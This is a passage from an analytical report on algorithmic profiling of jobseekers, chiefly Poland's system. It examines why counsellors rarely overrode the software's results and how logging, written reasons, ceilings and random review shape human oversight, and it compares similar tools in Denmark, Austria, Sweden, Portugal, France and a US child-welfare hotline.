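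Both experiments varied the advice but not the time available. The EDPS bases the link with time on a 2017 paper by Cummings about decision support, particularly in aviation. Cummings argued that people tend to stop looking for contradictory information once a computer has given them a solution, and that urgency can make this worse. A rushed counsellor may plausibly do the same, but a pilot has to act within seconds or minutes to avoid an accident, whereas a counsellor is in a hurry because other people are waiting and could in principle return to a case the next day.

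Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer to a computer more than to a person. Their participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, though people may still give too much weight to advice from either source.

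A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. When they repeated the design with more than 1,300 Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but no selective adherence either. They suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination.

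The best evidence from frontline staff that people prefer advice they already agree with comes from a study of Dutch police officers, *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023). The officers received recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Staff who rely on intuition in this way can correct a bad recommendation, but they may also reject a good one that contradicts a prejudice.

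Thea Snow's interviews with street-level staff, reported in *From satisficing to artificing*, point in a similar direction. Most staff said they combined algorithmic tools with their own judgement. Ignoring the tools was the next most common approach, and deferring to them was rare. These are the staff's own accounts, so they may understate deference, which few professionals would like to admit.

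OeAW's *Human in the loop*, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' notice of a seminar by Sztandar-Sztanderska, announces evidence that frontline staff in Poland relied too much on the algorithm's advice. Automation bias is only one possible cause of such over-reliance. A counsellor may also see an error and let it pass because people are waiting, or accept profile III because she already thought the jobseeker only wanted health insurance.

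A third of the Polish counsellors surveyed in 2019 never or usually did not correct a profile that seemed wrong to them. The time and trouble of an override, or the fear of having to defend it, explains this better than agreement with the result does, though agreement can explain why so few profiles seemed wrong to counsellors.

Lack of time may also strengthen selective adherence, because a counsellor who learns little about a person has to rely on first impressions. One Danish caseworker told Flügge and Møller that staff may ask a scruffy, bearded man different questions from those they ask a young woman who has dressed for the appointment. The man can correct that impression in a long conversation, but he may not get the chance in four minutes.

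### What laboratory tasks leave out

These experiments differ from casework in ways that matter for the effects of time pressure. Participants were given the facts, whereas a counsellor has to get them from somebody who may be nervous, confused or unwilling to talk. A radiologist's assessment can be checked against a known diagnosis, but there was no known correct profile against which to check a Polish jobseeker's classification. In the experiments, nobody was waiting to be seen, and a mistake did not deny a real person a training course. The police experiment is closest to a counsellor's work because it used serving officers and a task from their own field, but it too involved a mock system.

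An experiment with employment counsellors could separate the effects of time more directly. Researchers could show counsellors recorded interviews and proposed classifications, giving half of them five minutes per case and the other half 20. In each half, some counsellors would have to explain every decision, and others only their changes to the classification. If the shorter time reduced overrides mainly among those who had to explain only changes, the likely cause would be the extra work of explaining an override. If it reduced overrides equally in both groups, counsellors would probably be failing to notice errors. To test how interview length affects the data, the researchers would also need cases in which a colleague had conducted the original interview in either five minutes or 20.

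### Whether more time would be enough

More time could raise or lower the override rate. Suppose that 30 percent of classifications are wrong, and that counsellors notice 10 percent of the errors and correct half of those. The override rate is then 1.5 percent. If longer interviews improve the data so that only 20 percent of classifications are wrong, but counsellors still notice 10 percent of the errors, the rate falls to 1 percent. If the extra time also helps them notice 30 percent of the errors, the rate rises to 3 percent. Jobseekers are better off in both cases.

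The override rate may stay the same even when more time improves decisions. For example, if software sorts 100 jobseekers into two groups and misclassifies 20, a hurried counsellor who overrides whatever does not fit her first impression might change five wrong results and five correct ones. She would correct five errors and introduce five new ones, leaving the total at 20. With more time, she might override ten results that are all wrong, which would reduce the total to ten. Her override rate would be 10 percent in both cases.

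In Poland, overrides probably became more common after the first months, but interviews were still so short in 2015 that extra time is unlikely to be the reason. The Polish case therefore doesn't show whether counsellors override more often when they have more time.

Longer interviews would have been possible but would have taken much more of counsellors' time. Interviewing 234 people once for 20 minutes each takes 78 hours, compared with about 20 hours at the average interview length in December 2014. The difference is a little over seven working days per counsellor, and the Danish experience suggests that explaining rules and duties could take up much of it. In some Polish offices, the extra time would have changed few recorded classifications because, the EDPS reports, local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from higher authorities.

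## How recording and checking overrides affects them

Managers in some Polish offices had reason to worry about scrutiny, because the software recorded every changed profile and the labour ministry could see the changes. Recording is the mildest of five common ways to monitor overrides. An employment service can also require a written reason or a supervisor's approval, set a target or ceiling for the override rate, or audit a sample of cases afterwards.

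The burden that recording and checking overrides places on a counsellor depends on the office. In an invented example, a counsellor would spend 20 minutes to put a jobseeker in the right group, and she considers a mistaken override as bad as a missed correction. If overriding placed no burden on her, she would do it whenever she was more than 50 percent sure that the result was wrong.

| Practice | What it costs the counsellor | Assumed cost | How sure she must be |
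|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | No work, but somebody may ask about the change | 2% chance of an hour's questioning: 1.2 minutes | 53% |
| Written reason | Time to think of a reason and type it | 4 minutes | 60% |
| Supervisor's approval | A written reason, a conversation and perhaps a refusal | 14 minutes | 85% |
| Target or ceiling | Nothing at first, but near a ceiling each override uses up one she may need later | Varies | Varies |
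| Audit of a sample | A chance of having to defend the decision | 5% chance of an hour's questioning: 3 minutes | 58% |

Requiring a supervisor's approval takes the most time, but it also protects the counsellor, because a supervisor who has agreed to a change shares the blame if it goes wrong. In an office where staff mainly fear blame, requiring approval could therefore lead to more overrides than only logging them.

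A ceiling on overrides works differently because each override leaves a counsellor fewer for her other cases. A counsellor with 200 cases and a ceiling of 5 percent can make ten overrides. If she finds 16 results that are clearly wrong, she must leave six uncorrected. A minimum target has the opposite problem. If she has to make ten overrides and finds only six errors, she must change four results she believes are right.

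### The Polish warning and the ministry's letters

Poland logged changes to profiles and required a written reason for them. Counsellors could accept the proposed profile without explanation, but those who disagreed had to choose another and justify it. They also saw the green warning that they "should remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write that the written justification put counsellors off because it took time and the ministry might check it. In their 2022 article, they list electronic surveillance among the policy factors that shaped oversight.

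Official guidance presented overrides as exceptional, according to Panoptykon Foundation's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016). The report also found instructions in the documentation for staff to treat unemployed people with "limited trust", because they might deceive officials to get the profile they wanted. The handbook's example of a justified change is a jobseeker whose attitude contradicts his answers. This example fits the distrust but gives little encouragement to a counsellor who thinks the points are wrong.

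Such a counsellor would also have found it hard to write a convincing reason. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, the criteria for the profiles were unclear even to the staff who applied them. The counsellor could write that profile III did not suit the jobseeker, but not which answer had put her there or why that answer carried too many points. The jobseeker could ask for a new profile only if her circumstances had changed, so she depended on the counsellor to correct a profile that was wrong from the start.

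The ministry had no direct authority over counsellors, who worked for local government. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Together with the EDPS's report of managers who prohibited overrides, this suggests that the pressure not to override reached counsellors through their local managers. The ministry could see overrides, and managers did not want to explain them.

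The ministry seems to have wanted more overrides. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues report that it took several measures to encourage them, including the list of standard reasons in its letter to office directors of 3 November 2014. In a 2015 letter, probably the one it sent on 4 September, the ministry told directors that counsellors had changed 0.58 percent of profiles.

Directors might have taken that figure as a sign that their staff were too timid, but it also showed how easily an office could stand out. An office that profiled 2,000 people would make about 12 changes at the national rate. If its counsellors made 100, still only 5 percent, its rate would be more than eight times the national one. A cautious director might have preferred not to have to explain that difference, whatever the ministry intended.

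The letters did not end the reluctance, which a third of the counsellors surveyed in 2019 still reported. The list may have reduced the reluctance somewhat, but nobody asked counsellors the same question before it arrived, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

*Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) reports on a ministry survey from spring 2016, which 327 offices answered. Nearly 88 percent considered the range of help allowed for each profile inappropriate, and just over half found the system so inflexible that it sometimes prevented them from helping effectively. Yet counsellors could have made more help available to someone in profile III by moving her to profile II. Some may have been afraid to do so. Others may have thought it improper to change a profile they considered accurate just to get somebody onto a course, in which case they objected to the rules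 rather than the classification.

### Whether monitoring suppresses justified overrides

The case against the Polish arrangement rests on four premises:

1. Some results are wrong, and counsellors recognise some of these errors.
2. Changing a result costs the counsellor more than accepting it.
3. The extra cost is the same whether or not the change is right.
4. Counsellors respond to the cost by leaving some results alone that they believe are wrong.

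If all four hold, monitoring prevents some justified overrides.

The first premise has good support, although Polish law did not define a correct profile. Flaszyńska reports that the Supreme Audit Office found that jobseekers in most of the offices it inspected had trouble understanding some questions, and that staff were unsure how to interpret the suggested answers. The auditors thought this could lead to unsuitable profiles. A counsellor who had seen a jobseeker misunderstand a question had reason to doubt the resulting profile.

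The second premise is true of the software, which required counsellors to give an explanation only when they changed a classification. Fear of blame may add to the difference, as it may have for the bail judges in Albright's study.

The third premise is the weakest. A good reason takes as long to type as a bad one, but a counsellor who has a good reason can expect an easier conversation with her manager. Having to give a reason may also make a counsellor notice that she is overriding the classification only because she dislikes the jobseeker's manner. Monitoring would then stop bad overrides more often than good ones.

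The 2019 survey supports the fourth, though it does not show how much of the reluctance came from monitoring and how much from lack of time.

The argument supports a limited conclusion, but it does not show that monitoring makes classifications worse overall. Suppose that, without monitoring, counsellors would make 100 overrides, of which 70 would correct an error and 30 would create one, for a net reduction of 40 errors. Suppose also that requiring counsellors to give reasons stops 30 of the 100 overrides.

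| Overrides that the requirement stops | Errors corrected | Errors created | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 21 right, 9 wrong | 49 | 21 | 28 |
| 15 right, 15 wrong | 55 | 15 | 40 |
| 10 right, 20 wrong | 60 | 10 | 50 |

Monitoring helps if more than half of the overrides it stops would have been mistakes. The second row shows what happens if it deters good and bad overrides in proportion to their number, which is likely if the main deterrent is the time it takes to type a justification. If counsellors mainly fear having weak arguments exposed, the result would be closer to the last row. No published Polish figures show which row describes the country's offices.

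### What records of overrides are for

One good reason for an employment service to record overrides is equal treatment. If one counsellor moves every homeless person to profile III and a colleague does not, the help a homeless person gets depends on which counsellor they see. Without a record, neither the office nor the jobseeker could discover the difference.

Recording overrides can also help detect favouritism, which need not involve friends or bribes. Flaszyńska writes that low-paid staff in Polish offices often saw the bonus for getting people into work as an extra month's salary. Such a bonus gives counsellors a financial reason to move promising people into the group that gets the most help and difficult ones out of it. A log can reveal this pattern because it shows which way people were moved.

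A log that records only changes can also miss unequal treatment. For example, a counsellor might have 40 men and 40 women in profile III, with ten of each placed there by mistake by the software. If she corrects the mistake for eight of the men but only two of the women, all ten overrides are right, and a reviewer who reads only those files will find nothing to criticise. The reviewer has to check accepted results as well to find the eight women and two men she left in the wrong profile.

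Records of overrides can also show where the tool fails. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, the Polish designers had this in mind before the launch, and a 2013 report on the pilot proposed relying on staff intuition and treating corrections as a signal that the tool had measured something wrongly. This is a sensible use of counsellors' knowledge, but it only works if they are willing to correct the tool. The ministry ignored this condition when it later cited the low override rate as evidence for the tool. Discouraging overrides makes a tool look more accurate by this measure.

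*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that human oversight needs continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective, and that without this, oversight could even make matters worse for the people affected. A service that kept no record of overrides could hardly make such an assessment.

All three purposes require records. None of them requires that only the counsellors who disagree have to explain themselves.

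### Supervisors in Allegheny County

The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, requires a supervisor's approval for some overrides. When somebody reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener gathers information and a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool produces a risk score from 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. For the highest-risk cases, investigation is the default, and only a supervisor can override that default.

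Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed staff there for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, published in 2022. Workers drew on knowledge of the family and the caller that the program did not have. They also believed the program's score did not match the decision they had to make, because it predicted the risk of a child's removal from home over the following years, while they were mainly concerned with the child's immediate safety. They described pressure from the organisation not to disagree with the score too often.

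This pressure resembles the Polish one, but workers in Allegheny still disagreed with the score in many cases. How accurate those decisions were is a separate question. They may have kept disagreeing partly because a supervisor took part in every decision anyway, so disagreement required no unusual step. The screener also had a colleague to discuss the case with, whereas a Polish counsellor who disagreed with the software had only a text box and a warning.

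The interviews are good evidence that workers felt pressure, but they cannot show how many overrides it prevented. To estimate that number, researchers would need to compare periods or teams with different rules but the same mix of cases.

### Ceilings in probation

Probation services in North America classify offenders with risk assessments that usually include a "professional override". Guidance on these tools often treats an override rate above roughly 10 percent as a warning sign. The Annie E. Casey Foundation, an American charity that promotes detention reform, has recommended keeping overrides to about 15 to 20 percent in juvenile detention screening, which probation staff often carry out.

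A ceiling on overrides is meant to keep decisions consistent, which a tool cannot do if staff set it aside whenever they like. A ceiling makes sense as an alarm. If overrides jump from 8 to 30 percent, either the tool no longer fits the cases or staff have stopped using it, and somebody should find out which. It makes less sense as a limit on each officer, because the right number of overrides depends on how often the tool is wrong. The figures for these ceilings seem to rest on professional experience, not on trials comparing different ceilings.

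A ceiling on overrides also does not control their direction. In American federal probation, Thomas Cohen and colleagues found in 2016 that nearly all overrides moved people to a higher risk level, which means closer supervision. An office can stay within its ceiling even if every override leads to stricter treatment. In an employment service, this would happen if an office made few changes but moved all of those jobseekers into profile III.

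A 2011 Kentucky law made release without cash bail the default for defendants whom a risk assessment rated as low or moderate risk. Judges who wanted to depart from that default had to give a written reason, though a few words were enough. Megan Stevenson reported in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges' bail practice changed markedly at first and then drifted back towards their old habits. Requiring reasons therefore does not always stop people from overriding an assessment. But judges are used to giving reasons and have no manager who can tell them to stop overriding, so the result is weak evidence about junior staff in a busy office.

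### What people have to answer for

Experiments on automation bias suggest that accountability can make people check a computer's advice more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. The students could miss a problem because the aid did not report it, or follow a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors.

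The effect was less clear among professionals. In an earlier experiment, published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling airline pilots they would have to account for their performance made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. External accountability may add little for people who already expect to answer for their work, or a short announcement in an experiment may be too weak to change professional habits.

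In a 1999 review of accountability research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully if they know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and how they reach the decision, and that has not revealed its own view. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it.

Polish counsellors knew from the start that the system recorded changes, but their situation otherwise fitted these conditions poorly. The ministry had designed the tool and presented its results as objective, so counsellors could guess which answer was safer. They had to justify departing from the proposal, but did not have to show that their decisions were correct. The students in the flight simulator had to answer for following a wrong instruction as much as for ignoring a correct one. Their results therefore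 support checking the quality of decisions, but not checking only those that differ from the system's proposal. The Polish kind of accountability may even have increased automation bias, because it gave counsellors a reason to stop thinking once they had seen a profile they could accept without explanation.

None of these studies involved jobseekers, and participants were held accountable only during a session in a laboratory or simulator. Sztandar-Sztanderska's 2025 study of oversight in the Polish employment service covers the relevant setting, but it examined an existing system and did not assign counsellors to different kinds of monitoring.

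### Checking agreement as well as disagreement

The simplest even-handed rule is to require a reason whether the counsellor accepts or changes the classification. This removes the advantage of accepting, but it takes a lot of time. A Polish counsellor with 65 interviews a day would have needed more than an hour a day to spend one minute writing each reason. She would soon have started pasting the same sentence into every file, such as "the profile fits the person's situation".

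A less time-consuming version would have the software ask for a reason in a random 5 percent of cases, whatever the counsellor decided. With 65 interviews a day, that is about three reasons, or 13 minutes at four minutes each. Accepting and changing a profile would then take the same time on average. The software must ask only after the counsellor has made her final decision, because knowing that she has to give a reason may change what she decides. But most overrides would have no recorded reason, so jobseekers might never learn why a counsellor changed their profile. An office could avoid this by requiring reasons for changes that take away help, though this would make those changes harder than others.

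The counsellor could also record her own judgement before she sees the software's result. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021, along with two other ways of making people think before they accept advice, in an online experiment with 199 participants. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them least. An employment service could also use the recorded judgements to see how often counsellors first disagree with the software and then accept its result. But a counsellor with four minutes for an interview may enter a careless first judgement, or leave the choice to the software by always entering profile II.

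Random review puts less work on counsellors and more on reviewers. Suppose an office classifies 1,000 people and counsellors change 50 of the results. A random sample of 100 files would contain only about five changed results, too few to judge them by. Reviewing all 50 changed results and a random 50 of the accepted ones is better. If the reviewers think ten of the 50 accepted results are wrong, the office can estimate that about 190 of all 950 accepted results are wrong, with a wide margin of error. If they also disagree with ten of the 50 changes, there are clearly more errors among the accepted results than among the changed ones.

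The reviewers should not know what the software proposed or what the counsellor did, or they may defer to one or the other. Some of the jobseekers in the sample also need a short second interview, since a file with wrong or deliberately chosen answers will support the profile based on them. Medicine and other fields have long used second opinions to check decisions, but there seem to be no published trials of random review of accepted classifications in an employment service.

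The reasons counsellors record for overrides help designers repair a tool only if they identify what went wrong. A code such as "the answer was missing from the list" shows designers that the questionnaire needs changing, while "the jobseeker misunderstood the question" points to the wording and "new medical information" to out-of-date data. "Profile does not fit" doesn't identify a fault they can fix. A service could offer the same codes to counsellors who accept a result but see a problem with the form, so that they can report a fault without challenging a classification.

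In Poland, past overrides helped to justify the new boundaries between profiles, but the questionnaire's lack of suitable answer options was still a common problem in 2019. After profiling ended that June, the ministry kept the questionnaire as an optional aid to interviews and asked offices what to change. Flaszyńska reports that 129 offices sent proposals and 15 met with the ministry. Counsellors could then enter answers as text, so they could record homelessness or a criminal record, and they no longer had to produce a score. The ministry did not change how the two scales were calculated, because it wanted to preserve their statistical reliability.

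## Advisory and binding tools in other countries

A tool's formal authority depends mainly on what happens when the counsellor leaves the result alone, and on what she must do to change it. In Poland, a counsellor who did nothing about a proposed profile thereby accepted it. Doing nothing about Denmark's national risk score had no such effect, because the score did not assign jobseekers to groups with their own help and duties.

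Some tools produce a score that the counsellor may ignore. Others, as in Poland, produce a result that takes effect unless she changes it. A few produce results that she can hardly change, or that take effect before she has seen the case. Official descriptions obscure these differences. *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services*, by Scott, Wang and colleagues, notes that the Dutch, Austrian and Polish services all presented their software as support for counsellors.

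### A Danish score that caseworkers could ignore

Danish job centres have long used statistical predictions. *A Danish Profiling System* (Rosholm, Svarer and Hammer, 2004) describes a model that predicted, at a person's first visit, whether they would be unemployed for more than another six months. Caseworkers based their assessment partly on this prediction.

A later national tool, introduced in July 2015, covered people with unemployment insurance. When they registered online, they could answer 12 questions about their education, job search and expectations, and about 40 percent did. The software combined the answers with administrative records in a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. Harmon, Mahlstedt and Rasmussen (2024), in *Job Search, Overoptimism and Statistical Profiling*, reconstructed the tree, which used facts such as age, ethnicity,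 education, former industry and earlier unemployment to predict whether a person would be out of work for at least 26 weeks. For example, a jobseeker with a health education who had not worked in the past year counted as high-risk only if she was over 29.

The caseworker saw whether the person was high-risk and could use that information as she liked. Most caseworkers told the national labour market agency that it did not influence their counselling. People can be wrong about what influences them, so Harmon and colleagues also checked the records. They compared jobseekers just above an age limit in the tree with similar jobseekers just below it. The two groups differed in little except the result, so any difference in their treatment would probably have come from the tool. The researchers found no evidence that the result changed how often caseworkers met jobseekers or whether they assigned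 them to a programme. Caseworkers may still have given different advice in the meetings, which these records would not show.

One reason for the lack of interest may be that caseworkers did not know how to use the prediction. In *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) observed that caseworkers struggled to understand it and that its value was unclear to them and to the unemployed. A warning that somebody may be out of work for six months does not identify the obstacle, so the caseworker still has to find out whether it is a missing qualification, poor health or a shortage of local jobs.

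### The jobseeker's own estimate

Seidelin, Moreau and colleagues audited the Danish tool in dialogue with the agency that ran it (*Auditing Risk Prediction of Long-Term Unemployment*, 2022). They found that the formal documentation differed from the code used to tune the model. The model used a variable called "origin", and the documentation did not cover the implications of predicting employment from personal characteristics. The model also relied on the jobseeker's own estimate of how long finding a job would take. The first version did not use this estimate, and the agency revised the model after August 2017, so they probably audited a later version.

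The Danish jobseekers whom Harmon and colleagues examined were too optimistic about how soon they would find work. Of the group, 48.5 percent expected to find a job within three months, but only 31 percent did. While 2 percent expected to need more than six months, 40 percent still had no job after six months.

Jobseekers' estimates of how long they will take to find work can improve a prediction even if they are optimistic. If everybody guessed half the true time, the model could correct for it and still identify who was likely to need longest. The problem arises when some people are more optimistic than others. Suppose two women will both need eight months, but one says two months and the other says eight. A model that relies on their answers will give the confident woman a lower risk score. If help depended on the score, she would get less of it because of her confidence. A caseworker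 might notice the mistake when meeting her, but only if the caseworker knew how much that answer had affected the score.

In Denmark, little help depended on the score, so the error mattered less than it would have in Poland. The agency abolished the risk assessment in March 2022, and the studies of its use therefore describe a past practice. They also concern a different group from the cash-benefit recipients whom caseworkers privately called "heavy" or "light".

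### Advice in Portugal and France

Portuguese counsellors decide which training or other help to offer jobseekers, and the risk score is one factor they can consider. The employment service's model classifies people as high, medium or low risk, according to DSSG's *Predicting long-term unemployment in Portugal*, which describes a project to improve the model. In *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020) used mixed methods to study counsellors' views and practices. They were interested in whether counsellors stayed attached to a decision or became detached from it.

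This distinction matters because either attitude can lead to the same recorded decision. One counsellor might tell a jobseeker that he must take a course because the system has put him in the high-risk group. Another might see the same score, ask about his last three jobs and choose the same course for reasons of her own. Both have followed the score, but only the second could explain the decision if he objected. Zejnilović and colleagues conclude that the promised benefits of these tools, such as equal treatment, are complicated to achieve in a working agency. Their evidence predates the pandemic, and it is uncertain whether Portuguese offices still use the same model in 2026.

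In France, Delpierre, Demazière and El Fatihi (2024) describe how statistical profiling gained acceptance in the employment service as "stealth legitimization" of a controversial tool. Advisory status can help a tool gain acceptance, because counsellors have less reason to fight a score they may ignore and a ministry has less to defend in public. But once the score is on counsellors' screens, managers may later decide to tie meetings or budgets to it. The French service became France Travail in January 2024 and now serves many more people, including recipients of the minimum income benefit, so findings from its predecessor may not describe how counsellors use scores today.

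### Austria's default and the reasons to change it

Austria's employment service, known as AMS, planned a tool with more authority. AMS began work on it in 2016, started testing it in late 2018 and intended to make it compulsory for counsellors from 1 January 2021. The tool used ten kinds of data, which Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, listed in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023): age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupation, earlier career, the regional labour market and how long the person had been registered.

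From these the software estimated a person's chance of working a certain number of days within a certain period. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter and colleagues, 2020), the main critical study of the tool, gives the cut-offs. The software classed people as having high prospects if their chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months was above 66 percent, and low prospects if their chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years was below 25 percent. Everybody else was in the middle group. Unlike a Polish profile, such a forecast could turn out to be right or wrong.

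AMS wanted to spend the most on the middle group. According to PPC Land's trade press article *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people with low prospects could still use 90 to 95 percent of the support on offer, but not expensive specialised training. Being classified as having low prospects therefore affected jobseekers less than being put in profile III did in Poland, unless they wanted that training.

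The counsellor had to discuss the result with the jobseeker and then make her own assessment. If they disagreed, she recorded this in the agreement about the jobseeker's support. She could correct the computed value, and the software could not later overwrite her correction. A staff member at each regional office checked results that counsellors found implausible, and jobseekers could complain to an ombudsman.

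The training also gave counsellors reasons for departing from a result. The tool left out motivation, addiction, debt and housing, and distinguished only three levels of education. A counsellor who learned that a jobseeker was about to lose his flat could cite this as something the tool had left out. Polish counsellors, who did not know how the points worked, often had no such argument.

While the Polish warning about registered changes could discourage counsellors from changing results, Austrian offices were supposed to track changes so that they could step in when a counsellor routinely accepted the results. This would have removed one reason for leaving a doubtful result alone. It could also have led a counsellor who agreed with the tool to change a few results for the sake of appearances.

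### What the Austrian courts could and could not know

Austria's data protection authority banned the tool in August 2020, before it became compulsory. It accepted that internal guidelines gave counsellors the final decision, but argued that these guidelines did not bind AMS and could not rule out decisions based on the score alone. It also noted that counsellors might routinely adopt the score in shortened consultations.

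The Federal Administrative Court disagreed in December 2020. It relied on the guidelines and training, and held that possible breaches of them by counsellors were a separate matter. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) set that judgment aside. It held that giving counsellors the final say did not resolve the case, because the score could still determine which group they put a jobseeker in. The lower court had not established what else counsellors considered and how much it counted, so it had to hear the case again.

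On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS. This time it looked at how counsellors were supposed to use the tool and found that they played a substantial part in the decision. It saw no indication that they would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions and the controls.

That conclusion is reasonable as regards the design, but there was little evidence about counsellors' habits. Nobody had observed Austrian counsellors using the tool for years under a compulsory rule, with full waiting rooms and budgets attached to the groups. No override rate from the test phase seems to have been published either. Poland's rules also gave counsellors the final decision, yet they changed fewer than one result in a hundred, which a court would not have predicted from reading only the Polish handbook in early 2014. Austria had better safeguards, so its counsellors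 might well have made more corrections, but how many more is unknown.

Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says that the court's decision supports the tool's continued use, provided that human oversight remains integral. But AMS had already had to delete everything connected with the project in autumn 2020, losing development work worth about 2.5 million euros, as its head, Johannes Kopf, explains in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Kopf says that AMS will not revive the tool and that today one would probably use AI instead of the earlier regression model.

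### Sweden's move towards a binding result

Assadi and Lundin (2018) studied whether caseworkers at the Swedish employment service followed the rules for using an earlier assessment tool. They found that those who had worked there longer were less inclined to do so. Breaking these rules is different from overriding a result. A caseworker who never opens the tool breaks the rules but has no result to change, so an override statistic would leave her out.

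Since 2020 the service has used a newer statistical tool when deciding whom to refer to private firms that help people find work. Caseworkers formally make the decision, but the service has expected them to follow the tool's recommendation in ordinary cases, so it is closer to binding than the tool Assadi and Lundin studied. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, criticise the newer tool as opaque. It uses a neural network, a kind of model whose individual results are hard to explain.

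One argument for restricting caseworkers is that the result affects what a firm earns, so the firm has a reason to press them to put jobseekers in a group for which it is paid more, as some American foster parents pressed for higher scores. A fixed result protects the budget and the caseworker from this pressure. But the caseworker may know that a man's illness makes the recommendation unsuitable, and an opaque model makes it harder for her to show that the result has left something out. The 2018 findings cannot show how often this happens, because they concern an older tool and a routine that gave caseworkers more freedom.

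### Results that take effect before the counsellor sees them

Software can also influence which jobseekers a counsellor meets. According to *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023), the Dutch Work Profiler selects who automatically gets an appointment, and Flanders has used its scores in a similar way. Counsellors can disagree with the score of a jobseeker they meet, but they have no opportunity to do so for those they don't meet.

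Suppose an office can see 30 of 100 newly unemployed people early, and the tool chooses which 30. If 20 of the 100 need early help and the tool selects only 12 of them, counsellors can help only those 12 early, even if they judge everyone they see perfectly. The other eight have to wait for a later invitation, and override statistics will not include them.

Although caseworkers could ignore the Danish tool, it also had an effect of this kind. As soon as high-risk jobseekers finished the online questionnaire, they received a message saying that finding work might be difficult and advising them to plan the next steps with their caseworker, who could not stop or soften the message.

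Harmon and colleagues found that people just over an age limit, who got the message, were 6.8 percentage points (about 16 percent) less likely to be on unemployment benefits 26 weeks later. Not all of them had found work. The table gives percentage-point estimates for four groups.

| Group | On unemployment benefits | In paid work | Other notable changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in their late twenties | −29.7 | +14.2 | Education benefits: +6.8 |
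| Women in their late twenties | −4.6 | −9.4 | Parental leave: +5.9; no job or benefits: +9.5 |
| Men in their mid-fifties | −1.9 | −5.5 | Sickness benefits: +3.5; no job or benefits: +4.5 |
| Women in their mid-fifties | −8.9 | +5.3 | None clear |

None of the four estimates for paid work is statistically significant, and the figures for young men are based on only 454 people. The evidence is stronger for the increases in parental leave and in young women without a job or benefits. Harmon and colleagues infer that the message encouraged some people to search harder and discouraged others from searching at all.

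The tool therefore changed what jobseekers did, but apparently didn't change caseworkers' decisions about meetings and programmes. It was advisory for caseworkers, but jobseekers received an official warning, and a caseworker could correct a mistaken warning only after the jobseeker had read it.

### Why the override rates do not compare

Catalan counsellors changed 20 percent of the results and Polish counsellors 0.58 percent in the first six months. Denmark has no comparable rate because its tool produced scores without proposing a decision for caseworkers to accept or replace. Caseworkers changed no scores, but most of them said that they took no notice of them.

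| Tool | If the counsellor did nothing | What researchers have measured | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | The score had no effect on help, but the jobseeker had already read the message | Meetings, programmes and jobseekers' later benefits and work | Abolished in March 2022 |
| Portugal | She still had to choose what help to offer | Counsellors' views and practices | Uncertain |
| France | She could leave the score unused | How the tool gained acceptance | Uncertain since the service became France Travail |
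| Austria | The computed group would have stood, though she was supposed to assess it | No published override rate | Data deleted in 2020, no plans to revive it |
| Sweden, newer tool | The recommendation normally decides the referral | Transparency and trustworthiness, not a comparable override rate | Successor to the tool studied in 2018 |

The Danish method offers a better comparison than override rates, because it measures what the result changes. For people close to a cut-off, let

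I = Pr(programme | high-risk result) − Pr(programme | low-risk result).

Suppose there are 100 people on each side of the cut-off, and a high-risk result is supposed to lead to a programme. Counsellors send 90 of the high-risk people and 30 of the low-risk people to one. The influence I is then 60 percentage points. They have departed from the result in ten cases on one side and 30 on the other, or 20 percent in all. With equal numbers on both sides, the departure rate r and the influence always have the relation

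I = 1 − 2r.

Far from the cut-off, a counsellor may accept nearly every result because she would have decided the same way herself. Close to the cut-off, the people on either side are almost alike, so a counsellor who ignored the tool would treat them alike and depart from its result in half of the cases. If a counsellor departs from it in only 1 percent of these cases, the tool's result determines the decision, even if the guidelines call it advisory.

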